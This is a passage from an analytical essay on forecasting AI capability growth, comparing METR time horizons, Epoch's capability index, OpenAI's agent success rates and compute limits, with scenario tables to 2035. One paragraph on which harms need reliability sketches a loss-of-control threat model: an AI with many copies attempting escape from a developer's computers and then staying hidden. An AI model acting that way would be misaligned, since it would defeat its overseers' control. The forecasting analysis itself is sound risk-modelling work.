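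Lee doubts that anyone can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. His rounded horizons are 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The next table gives the doubling time in months between an early model and Opus 4.6, using the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval, then the central estimate, then the top.

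| Starting model | Opus 4.6 at 5 hours | At 12 hours | At 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 35 months earlier | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| o1, 14 months earlier | 4.8 | 3.4 | 2.1 |

The uncertainty about this one model changes the doubling time by a factor of 1.6 with the longer window and 2.3 with the shorter one. A proper regression uses every model in between, so it depends less on the last one, but a short window always gives the last few models more influence.

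The human times are another possible source of error. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR took them from a very small and biased sample of its peers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. A systematic error as large as the spread between people moves the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raises them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

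If the people METR timed were all slower than typical professionals by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, and the line on a logarithmic chart would move up without getting steeper. Witkin's objection to the sample is therefore stronger against the claim that an AI can do 12-hour tasks than against an estimate of the doubling time.

An error that grows with task length would change the measured doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving its hardest tasks to its strongest people, though he could not test this. If those people were twice as fast as the ones who did the easy tasks, the recent horizons should be twice as long, and Lee's figures from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 would give a doubling every 4.1 months instead of 4.7.

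In an October 2026 re-analysis, Nguyen and Fithian question METR's equation, which assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced log₂ t, where t is human time, with a flexible curve shared by all the models and fitted to the results. The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one. Their version also predicted held-out results better than METR's, mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which belong to the GPT-4 generation.

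A flat stretch like this can make steady improvement look like acceleration. Suppose an AI's ability improves at a constant rate that doubles its horizon every 6 months outside the flat stretch. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is 3.3 doublings and would normally take 20 months, but assume it takes 5 because the tasks hardly get harder. Going from 30 minutes to 4 hours is another 3 doublings and takes the usual 18 months. A fit that starts at 3 minutes will show 6.3 doublings in 23 months, or one every 3.6 months, although the rate of improvement never changed. METR's series since 2023 starts in this region, with GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes.

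METR's published horizons convert ability to minutes incorrectly, which keeps this problem from seriously damaging the case for a speed-up. METR's straight line cuts through the flat stretch, so its horizons behave more like a rescaled ability score. Nguyen and Fithian's own ability scores, which involve no conversion to minutes, match the logarithm of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² of 0.996). A speed-up in METR's series is therefore also a speed-up in estimated ability, and the flat stretch can't explain much of it.

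It does weaken claims about growth in minutes during 2023 and 2024, when the leading models crossed the flat stretch. A modeller who adopts their corrected horizons should not begin a fit between 2 and 30 minutes. Their result doesn't rule out Lewis's suspicion that the bend appeared because METR joined two sets of tasks, since the ability scores come from the same tasks. They add that the straight line may not continue for longer tasks. A change of pace that appears with METR's new tasks of November 2026 could come from the tasks.

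Outside METR's data, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It found no speed-up on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, but it had little chance of detecting one because only about a year of the data came from before reasoning models. These results make a speed-up likely in software and mathematics, but a modeller who also applied it to persuasion or laboratory skills would be making an assumption.

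### What the Epoch index adds

Epoch AI's index can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Suppose α is 1 in the formula from the previous section, and model A scores 73% on benchmark X and 50% on benchmark Y. Y is then one unit harder than X. If a later model B scores 73% on Y and 50% on a new benchmark Z, B is one unit more capable than A, even though both have the same pair of scores. The actual calculation finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the observed scores, then rescales them.

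Because Epoch can add harder benchmarks in this way, the index is less exposed to the ceiling that limited METR's tasks. But as Nguyen and Fithian point out, Epoch doesn't tie the index to anything outside the benchmarks. Unlike a horizon of 16 hours, which refers to tasks that someone can look at, a score of 160 doesn't refer to any particular task.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score has risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later Epoch estimate, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. So on this index, growth among public models sped up in 2024 and has continued at about the same rate since.

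The index is good for ranking models from different years, noticing a change of pace, and roughly estimating where a model stands if METR hasn't measured it. It can't supply a danger threshold, because no score is known to correspond to a level of harm. Using it to extend METR's chart is also risky. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons extrapolated from ECI scores greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. This is mainly an objection to treating benchmark horizons as measures of real work, and it applies to METR's series too.

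### Checking one series against the other

To compare the two series, a modeller needs to know how many ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. Epoch gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8, o1 142.3, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. The table pairs these scores with Lee's time horizons, including 3 hours for GPT-5, and with a 40-hour horizon for Astra.

| From | To | ECI points gained | Doublings of the 50% horizon | Points per doubling |
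|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | o1 | 16.5 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| o1 | GPT-5 | 7.7 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra | 17 | 3.7 | 4.5 |

At 5 points per doubling, the horizon doubles every four months if scores rise 15 points a year, and every 4.3 months if they rise 14. The same conversion should be roughly right for the 80% horizon, because METR finds the two trends similar. The lowest conversion in the table, 3.5 points, shortens the doubling time to between 2.8 and 3 months, but that row covers only eight months and two noisy horizons. METR's January interval for GPT-5, for example, runs from about 2 to 8 hours.

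This check tests something only if the conversion and the yearly rise come from different periods. Otherwise the ECI points cancel out and the calculation just returns the doubling time of the horizons. The conversion of 5 points per doubling comes from GPT-4 and o1, which cover March 2023 to December 2024, and the rise of 14 points a year comes from the period since September 2024. Together they predict that the horizon doubles every 4.3 months after o1. If Astra's horizon is 40 hours, the horizon doubled about every 3.6 months between o1 and Astra.

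An error of about a fifth is reasonably small for data like these, but the result isn't independent confirmation, because both series test many of the same models on tasks that a program can score.

### Choosing the series, the success rate and the window

The choice should start from the harm in the scenario and not from the chart that looks best. A workable order is:

1. Choose the series. If the modeller can justify a danger threshold in hours of checkable software work, time horizons are the natural series. Otherwise ECI can help to estimate the pace, but the threshold has to come from somewhere else.
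2. Choose the success rate. For a long operation that nobody supervises, 80% is already low. For an attacker who can try repeatedly at little cost, 50% may be enough, but repetition helps less than it seems to. Three independent tries at 50% succeed at least once 87.5% of the time. If the AI always completes a third of the tasks, always fails a third and has even odds on the rest, three tries succeed on only 62.5%. The 80% horizon also stays below the measurement ceiling for longer.
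3. Set the window before fitting. Models since 2023 are a reasonable base, because METR tested them on the same tasks and the window is long enough to survive one bad measurement. Fit the longer and shorter windows too, and report all three.
4. Remove the newest model and fit again, then remove the two newest. ErnestScribbler's variations in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, so a much larger change here means that the newest models matter more than all of that uncertainty about the people.
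5. Fit the data up to an earlier date and predict a later model, as in the test with Astra above.

This leads to a central doubling time of about four months for software tasks in late 2026. Sensible alternatives are three months, which is close to the 89-day estimate, and five and a half months, which is close to the slow end of METR's interval since 2023. A seven-month doubling time fits the history since 2019 well, but it badly underpredicted progress in 2026.

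The most common sign of trouble is a fit that depends on the last two models, especially when their horizons are above the ceiling. Another is a change of pace that begins when the tests change. Adding unreleased models to a series of public ones can also create an apparent change of pace, because their capabilities appear on the chart earlier than they would at a normal release. TheZvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone are compatible with a single jump and an otherwise constant pace, but that this no longer holds when its internal models are included. The internal models may well show a real acceleration, but a modeller should fit them separately, using the date each model was ready.

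Mixing old and new estimates is harder to spot. GPT-5 has a horizon of 138 minutes on METR's old tasks and 214 minutes on the new ones. Opus 4.5, released three and a half months later, has a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks in the same January table. Combining GPT-5's value on the old tasks with Opus 4.5's on the new ones gives a doubling time of 90 days, compared with 188 days when both values come from the new tasks.

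## From benchmark scores to real work

The four-month doubling time applies to tidy software tasks that a program can score. Most real work is messier, and AI does worse at it. The right correction depends on whether the gap between benchmarks and real work stays constant or grows.

Suppose an AI's time horizon on real work is always a tenth of its benchmark horizon, and both double three times a year. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, so AI reaches each time horizon on real work 13 months after reaching it on the benchmark. If the gap also doubles every year, real-work horizons grow more slowly, doubling only twice a year, and after five years the gap has grown from 10-fold to 320-fold.

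### What OpenAI measured

The most detailed public data come from the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). It estimates how often coding agents (AI systems that write and run code to carry out a task) complete the work that OpenAI's researchers give them. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

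According to the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need, used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that edition had needed at least one human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in the November figures, a success means that nobody intervened. A modeller who combines the two editions into one series may therefore be mixing two definitions of success.

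Success rates also differ greatly between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks launching them, and 25% of tasks writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

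These differences matter because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement. If half the tasks are monitoring and half are launching, the overall success rate is 57%. If monitoring grows to 70% of the tasks, the rate rises to 66%, even though the agents have not improved at either kind of task.

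The bias can also go the other way, because people give better agents harder work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found that the share of individual users who had submitted at least one task of more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold from the start of the year. Grouping tasks by length removes some of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can still differ a lot in difficulty.

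### Turning success rates into horizons

We can compare these rates with METR's horizons by fitting METR's equation to them. The equation is a straight line for the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 at the 50% horizon and 1.39 at the 80% horizon. The geometric midpoints of OpenAI's two groups are 170 and 339 minutes, exactly one doubling apart.

In March the log-odds of success were −1.21 for the shorter tasks and −1.90 for the longer ones, a drop of 0.69 per doubling of task length. A line through these points reaches 50% success about 1.75 doublings (1.21/0.69) below 170 minutes, at 51 minutes, and 80% about 3.75 doublings below, at 13 minutes. In October the log-odds were −0.16 and −0.62, a drop of only 0.46 per doubling, which puts the 50% horizon at 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon at 16 minutes.

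Over those seven months, the 50% horizon had a doubling time of about 5 months, and the 80% horizon about 19 months. A modeller who needs 80% reliability might conclude that real progress has almost stopped.

Four numbers are too little evidence for that conclusion. The 80% horizons are extrapolations to tasks 10 to 13 times shorter than the midpoint of the shorter group. If October's rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, and if it had been 38%, 7 minutes. With the same changes, the 50% horizon stays between 2.0 and 2.3 hours.

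The two lines also cross at about 8 minutes. Taken literally, they mean that agents got worse at five-minute tasks between March and October, which is hard to believe.

Another option is to assume that the line moved but kept the same steepness. Two parallel lines with the average steepness miss each of OpenAI's four rates by less than 1.5 percentage points, but give a very different result.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
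|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, separate lines | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 50% horizon, parallel lines | 37 minutes | 2.5 hours | 3.5 months |
| 80% horizon, separate lines | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 80% horizon, parallel lines | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

If the lines are parallel, performance on real work improved as fast as benchmark scores did. We can't tell from OpenAI's rates for these two groups which version is right, so we have to use data on shorter tasks.

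### Shorter tasks, and Naam's case

Ramez Naam bases his objection to benchmark-based charts on such data. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Google published a similar chart when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, but the chart covers only one period, so it shows a level but no trend.

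Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. His unadjusted figure must therefore be below 16 minutes, which is closer to the estimate from the separate lines than to the 28 minutes from the parallel ones. So the October level of the 80% horizon is probably about right, but its growth since March is much less certain. If the March horizon was 7 minutes and rose to 16, it doubled every 5.7 months.

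Naam compares these horizons with predictions based on Epoch's capability scores, at about five points per doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, which implies predicted horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

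The gap is real, since Newsroom America reports that OpenAI itself found its models worse at tasks from employees than at METR's original tasks. But part of the factor of 33 may arise because experts work up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. Naam treats this difference as too small to explain the gap. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experienced researchers, though, up to a factor of ten comes from whose time is being measured, and the remaining gap could be as small as about 3.3. OpenAI's description of "estimated human time" is too vague to show whose time it means.

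The case for a widening gap is weaker, at least at 50% success. In October, GPT-6 Astra's benchmark horizon of 40 hours was about 18 times the horizon of 2.2 hours on real work. The gap for March depends on which model's benchmark horizon we use. Claude Opus 4.6, with 12 hours, gives a gap of 14 times. But OpenAI's researchers would have been using OpenAI's models, and GPT-5.2, released the previous December, had a horizon of about 6 hours, which gives a gap of 7 times. So the gap grew by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.5, and METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is wide enough to include no growth.

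The slower growth Naam finds at 80% success could have little to do with the agents. Suppose 15% of researchers' requests are so unclear or badly broken that no agent could complete them. No agent could then score above 85%, and an agent would need to complete 94% of the feasible tasks to score 80% overall. Even large improvements would barely move the 80% horizon. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, but it depends on an estimate of how many requests were impossible to complete.

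### Witkin's objections and METR's answers

If METR's tasks are unlike real work, we would expect a gap of this kind. Witkin bases much of his case on METR's own list of differences. A program scores every task, no other agents interfere, resources are rarely scarce, single mistakes seldom have serious consequences, and nothing changes unless the AI changes it. METR also rated its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". On the messier half, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

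Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the 30% is weak evidence about current ones. Whether models improve more slowly on messy tasks matters more for the curve. METR found in its original paper that success on messier and cleaner tasks had risen at similar rates, which suggests that messiness lowers performance but doesn't slow improvement. However, even METR's messy tasks could be scored by a program, so they aren't a full test of real work.

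Witkin also objects that models may have seen the answers. He says about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions. Of the 35 groups of tasks he could identify in METR's study, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. Having seen the answers would lengthen the models' horizons, and it could also make the trend too steep if newer models have memorised more of them.

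Witkin also criticises METR for recruiting the people it timed mainly through its employees' professional networks and for paying them by the hour, which rewards slowness. But METR also paid bonuses for success and for being fastest. On a task that takes people two hours on average, someone earning $75 an hour would gain $75 by taking an extra hour but risk losing a $150 bonus for the fastest time. The pay probably didn't lengthen the times much, and a constant bias would in any case shift the curve without flattening it.

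METR had disclosed many of the limits before Witkin wrote about them. It has since removed 15 tasks and updated 53 in its January 2026 revision, generally because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or an AI could easily cheat. These changes address the complaint about quality, but they don't make the tasks resemble an ordinary job.

### Tests of judgment

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR goes further by using tasks with no simple right answer. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

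METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. It's unclear how a design can be above the bar and still not useful, and Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Two verbal ratings a year apart also aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

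An earlier METR experiment compared AI with people on open-ended research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. METR used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Six AI models started from an already highly optimised record and could each spend up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and above those budgets people were cheaper.

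Results in this contest are easy to check, but finding an idea that works is hard. METR interviewed two of the most active participants, who said most of their time went into ideas that failed. So the way work is scored doesn't explain all of AI's weakness at open-ended tasks. A scenario that depends on AI choosing research directions or planning a long campaign needs a separate estimate of the AI's judgment, for which a software horizon divided by 18 or 33 is a poor substitute.

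### Applying the two corrections

The modeller should first check whether the danger threshold refers to real work or to a benchmark score. In the biorisk survey described earlier, the experts estimated the danger from an AI that matches virologists on a particular test. That threshold is a benchmark score, and the experts had to allow for the difference between the test and real laboratory work when they gave their probabilities. Delaying the capability curve to account for the same difference would count it twice.

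If the threshold does refer to real work, the level correction divides the benchmark horizon by the gap G, measured at one date and one success rate:

real horizon = benchmark horizon / G

delay = log₂ G × benchmark doubling time

With a four-month doubling time, an 18-fold gap delays the curve by 17 months, and Naam's 33-fold gap delays it by 20. If the threshold is measured in the hours a person new to the code would need, G should be smaller, because the experts' greater speed may explain part of the measured gap.

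The slope correction replaces the benchmark doubling time with the one for real work. The gap then widens by this many doublings a month:

1 / benchmark doubling time − 1 / real doubling time

If the doubling time is four months on the benchmark and five months on real work, the gap between them grows by 0.05 doublings a month, or about 1.5-fold a year. If the doubling time on real work is 19 months, the gap grows about fivefold a year. The corrections for the gap and the growth rate have to use the same success rate, because a gap measured at 80% combined with a growth rate measured at 50% doesn't match any actual series.

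The next table starts from the October horizons and shows when AI would reach a 40-hour horizon on real work. A four-month doubling time means the modeller applies only the level correction.

| Success rate | October 2026 horizon | Doubling time | 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 hours | 4 months | March 2028 |
| 50% | 2.2 hours | 5 months | July 2028 |
| 80% | 16 minutes | 4 months | March 2029 |
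| 80% | 16 minutes | 6 months | May 2030 |
| 80% | 16 minutes | 19 months | March 2038 |

At a 50% success rate, the choice of slope changes the date AI reaches the threshold by only four months, and five months is a reasonable central doubling time. At an 80% success rate, whether AI reaches the threshold before 2036 depends on the slope.

The 19-month rate deserves less weight than the six-month one, because it has odd consequences if the 50% horizon keeps doubling every five months. By October 2029, agents would complete half of all tasks that take a person eight working weeks, yet still fail one in five that take an hour. The two horizons have also grown at similar rates on METR's tasks. But Naam's series does point to slow growth at 80%, so a modeller should run the 19-month case separately rather than average it with the six-month one.

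### Which harms need reliability

Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a chart based on a 50% success threshold doesn't address reliable performance at all. How much that matters depends on the consequences of failure for the person or AI causing the harm.

Failures matter little in a search for security flaws. The attacker can usually test whether a flaw works, discard the bad results and keep going, and one success may be enough. Mass fraud is similar because the scheme can succeed even if most targets ignore the message. For harms like these, the modeller should use the 50% horizon, or the horizon at an even lower success rate, although extra attempts help less when an AI always fails at the same tasks.

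Long operations without checks are at the other extreme. If an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, and AI completes each with 80% reliability, the whole attack succeeds about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. If each failure can be noticed and the step retried once, an 80% step rises to 96%, assuming the tries are independent, and the whole attack succeeds 66% of the time. An attacker with a skilled helper who checks each step can therefore use a much less reliable AI than an attacker working alone. Biological attacks fall in between, since laboratory steps are slow and some mistakes only show up at the end.

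Loss of control may require an AI to succeed at some tasks only once in many attempts and at others almost every time. If failed attempts to escape from a developer's computers go unnoticed, an AI with many copies needs only one attempt to succeed. Staying hidden for months afterwards requires high reliability, because a single mistake can alert the people looking for the AI.

In accident scenarios, an AI causes harm by failing at something people have entrusted to it, such as running a power grid or a weapons system. An AI with a long 50% horizon and a short 80% horizon could be especially dangerous here, because it is impressive enough for people to trust but still fails often. The modeller needs the AI's failure rate on the work people actually give it and an estimate of how much they will give it.

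## Drawing the steady-scaling curve

The simplest steady-scaling curve extends the measured trend. Suppose the strongest AI in April 2026 had a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, the level at which METR's measurements became unreliable that spring. In the table, a work-year is 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | December 2027 | December 2030 | December 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 116 hours | 2 work-years | 780 work-years |
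| 4 months | 512 hours | 130 work-years | 4.3 million work-years |

For September 2026 the four-month line gives 38 hours and the seven-month line 26, against roughly 40 for GPT-6 Astra.

The choice of doubling time changes the 2035 value by a factor of 5,500. The starting level matters far less, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) also points out. If the true horizon in April 2026 was 32 hours, AI reaches every later milestone earlier by one doubling time, either four or seven months.

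A task of 4.3 million work-years would occupy 100,000 people for 43 years. Nobody could time people on it or check an AI's attempt, so beyond a few work-years the figures only count doublings and no longer describe tasks. In its paper, METR expects artificial general intelligence to have an "infinite" horizon, meaning that it could finish tasks of any length, though not necessarily every task. A straight line also doesn't show when the causes of the growth might weaken.

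### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from those causes. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. A × C is effective compute. A larger β means that improvements get harder to find faster as efficiency rises. If experimental compute grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/β times that rate. When training and experimental compute grow together, the result is:

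growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage rise in the horizon for each 1% rise in effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at 0.454, and quote an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Each doubling of compute produces 0.454 × (1 + 0.95), or about 0.89, doublings of the horizon. If compute quadruples every year, the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to METR's long-run rate. Halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

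They applied this to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting projection, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than it would without the slowdown. Higher milestones are delayed more because AI passes the lower ones before the slowdown starts. These dates are already too late because they extend the seven-month trend that underpredicted 2026, but the proportionality between compute and horizons could still hold.

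The evidence for steady scaling is modest. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where compute varies but the algorithms stay nearly the same. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon within each family and benchmark, and 95% after a correction for models with an inefficient balance of size and training data. However, they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened slightly at the top. When they allowed for diminishing returns, their estimate of how long the slowdown would delay a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

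The model also assumes that compute, not labour, limits research, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. It therefore suits a steady-scaling path but can't be used to judge whether AI will accelerate its own development. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little, as halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%.

### How fast the inputs are growing

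Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI elsewhere gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for leading training runs | 5× (4× to 6×) | 5.2 months |
| Cost of those runs | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
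| Capacity of new AI chips sold worldwide | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.5× (1.9× to 37×) | 6.6 months |

The compute and spending figures are consistent, since 3.5 times the spending at 1.49 times the performance per dollar buys 5.2 times the compute. Spending at the largest developers is still growing at about the 3.5-fold rate. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

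Efficiency is much less certain. Whitfill and colleagues calculated the estimate in the table as the part of horizon growth that compute doesn't explain, so multiplying it back into their model reproduces the trend they started from and tests nothing. The estimate does match an earlier one from language-model data. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues for a much higher figure, but for catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match a level that an earlier model has already reached. Commenters questioned how much the result depends on a few models such as Grok 3, and the data leave out closed models without good compute estimates. Later developers can also learn from the first model to reach a level, so a catch-up rate is probably too high for a curve of the strongest systems.

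### What could slow them before 2035

Chip supply is the nearest limit, but leading developers' computing power has so far grown faster than that supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled each year. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the stock in operation at the end of 2025. At those growth rates, two companies starting with 20% would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% after five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip supply.

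Growth in that industry has already slowed. The capacity of new chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited production in 2025, but processor dies did not. Serving customers also takes chips that could be used for training. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to serve AI output is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold.

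Electric power sets a looser limit for the next few years and a severe one after that. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects a "low double-digit" figure in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts and capacity then triples each year, OpenAI alone would need 324 gigawatts by the end of 2030. The Information cites a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts for data centre demand in that year. It also cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, 324 gigawatts would cost about $16 trillion.

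The Information thinks capital is already the main bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) disagrees, because investors lent nearly $50 billion for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Suppliers partly guaranteed most of these loans. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on $24 billion of debt that Broadcom backed, but wanted 8.5% on $4.5 billion that it didn't back and that ranked lower for repayment. Capital was therefore available in 2026, but at higher interest rates for riskier debt.

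Steady growth would make training costs implausible in the 2030s. A training run that cost $1 billion in 2026 would, at 3.5-fold growth a year, cost about $79 trillion in 2035, which is most of the world economy's current annual output. Revenue can't grow at such rates for long either. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026. If that revenue tripled every year, it would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years, though the paper doesn't offer this as a forecast. Either growth slows within that time or AI will have reshaped the economy.

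Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning and releasing a model. A developer can rent a small number of chips at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors also want to see returns from one stage before paying for the next. On this estimate, a trillion-dollar computing cluster arrives around 2035 instead of 2030. The 2025 essay predicted a slowdown soon, but spending figures for late 2026 don't yet show one at the leading developers.

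It is harder to estimate when data and latency will limit scaling. Latency is a limit because parts of each training step have to happen in sequence, so at some point adding chips no longer shortens a run. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined both constraints alongside power and chips, and concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations would probably be feasible by 2030. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶. Growth of fivefold a year would close this 400-fold gap in 3.7 years, by early 2029. These limits therefore allow growth at roughly the present rate until about 2030, but not until 2035. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, also argues that scaling will probably continue through 2030.

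### Reinforcement learning as a temporary boost

Part of the recent growth may come from raising reinforcement learning's share of training compute from a low base, which developers can do only once. Because the share began small, they could expand reinforcement learning quickly without expanding total compute at the same rate. Suppose it takes 1% of training compute and grows 20-fold a year while the total grows fourfold. Its share rises to 5% after one year and 25% after two. A third such year would take it to 125%, so its growth has to fall towards fourfold a year.

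The input model gives some support to this account. If γ stayed at 0.454 and training compute grew fivefold a year, efficiency would have to improve about 20-fold a year for horizons to double every four months. That rate is inside the interval of Whitfill and colleagues but almost six times their central estimate, so something beyond ordinary efficiency gains probably contributed. Epoch AI's index also gives some support. The best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which developers train heavily with reinforcement learning, but only 6 points a year among other models. The 6-point figure may be too low because developers have put their best work into reasoning models.

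So far neither the index nor Astra's rough horizon shows the boost fading. When it ends, horizons should grow more slowly from the level they have reached. After three years of doubling every four months, they are about 15 times longer than if they had doubled every seven months.

### Three variants

All three variants start at 16 hours in April 2026.

In the variant where the recent rate continues, the time horizon doubles every four months for the whole period. METR's recent measurements, two years of steady growth in Epoch's index and the developers' spending all support this variant for the next two or three years. It has little support after 2030, when it would need amounts of power and money that only a transformed economy could supply.

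In the variant that returns to the longer-run rate, the horizon doubles every four months until the end of 2026 and every seven months afterwards. This variant is based on METR's series since 2019, the compute model's predicted doubling time of 6.8 months, and the argument about reinforcement learning. The date of the change is a guess, and each year of delay multiplies all later values by 2.4.

The compute-slowdown variant lets the inputs set the pace. Since 2024, horizons have doubled about three times a year while OpenAI's compute has doubled about twice, a ratio of 1.5. Keep that ratio and let a leading developer's compute grow as follows:

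- fourfold a year until the end of 2028, as developers take a larger share of the world's chips
- 2.5-fold in 2029 and 2030, the rate at which sales of new capacity now grow
- 1.49-fold a year from 2031, when spending stays flat and only the chips improve

The horizon's doubling time lengthens from 4 months to 6 and then to 14 months. The last row of the table combines this slowdown with the end of the reinforcement-learning boost by lowering the ratio to 0.86 from the start of 2027 onward.

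| Variant | December 2027 | December 2030 | December 2035 | Reaches 1 work-year | Reaches 100 work-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent rate continues | 510 hours | 130 work-years | 4.3 million work-years | August 2028 | October 2030 |
| Return to longer-run rate | 210 hours | 3.7 work-years | 1,400 work-years | November 2029 | September 2033 |
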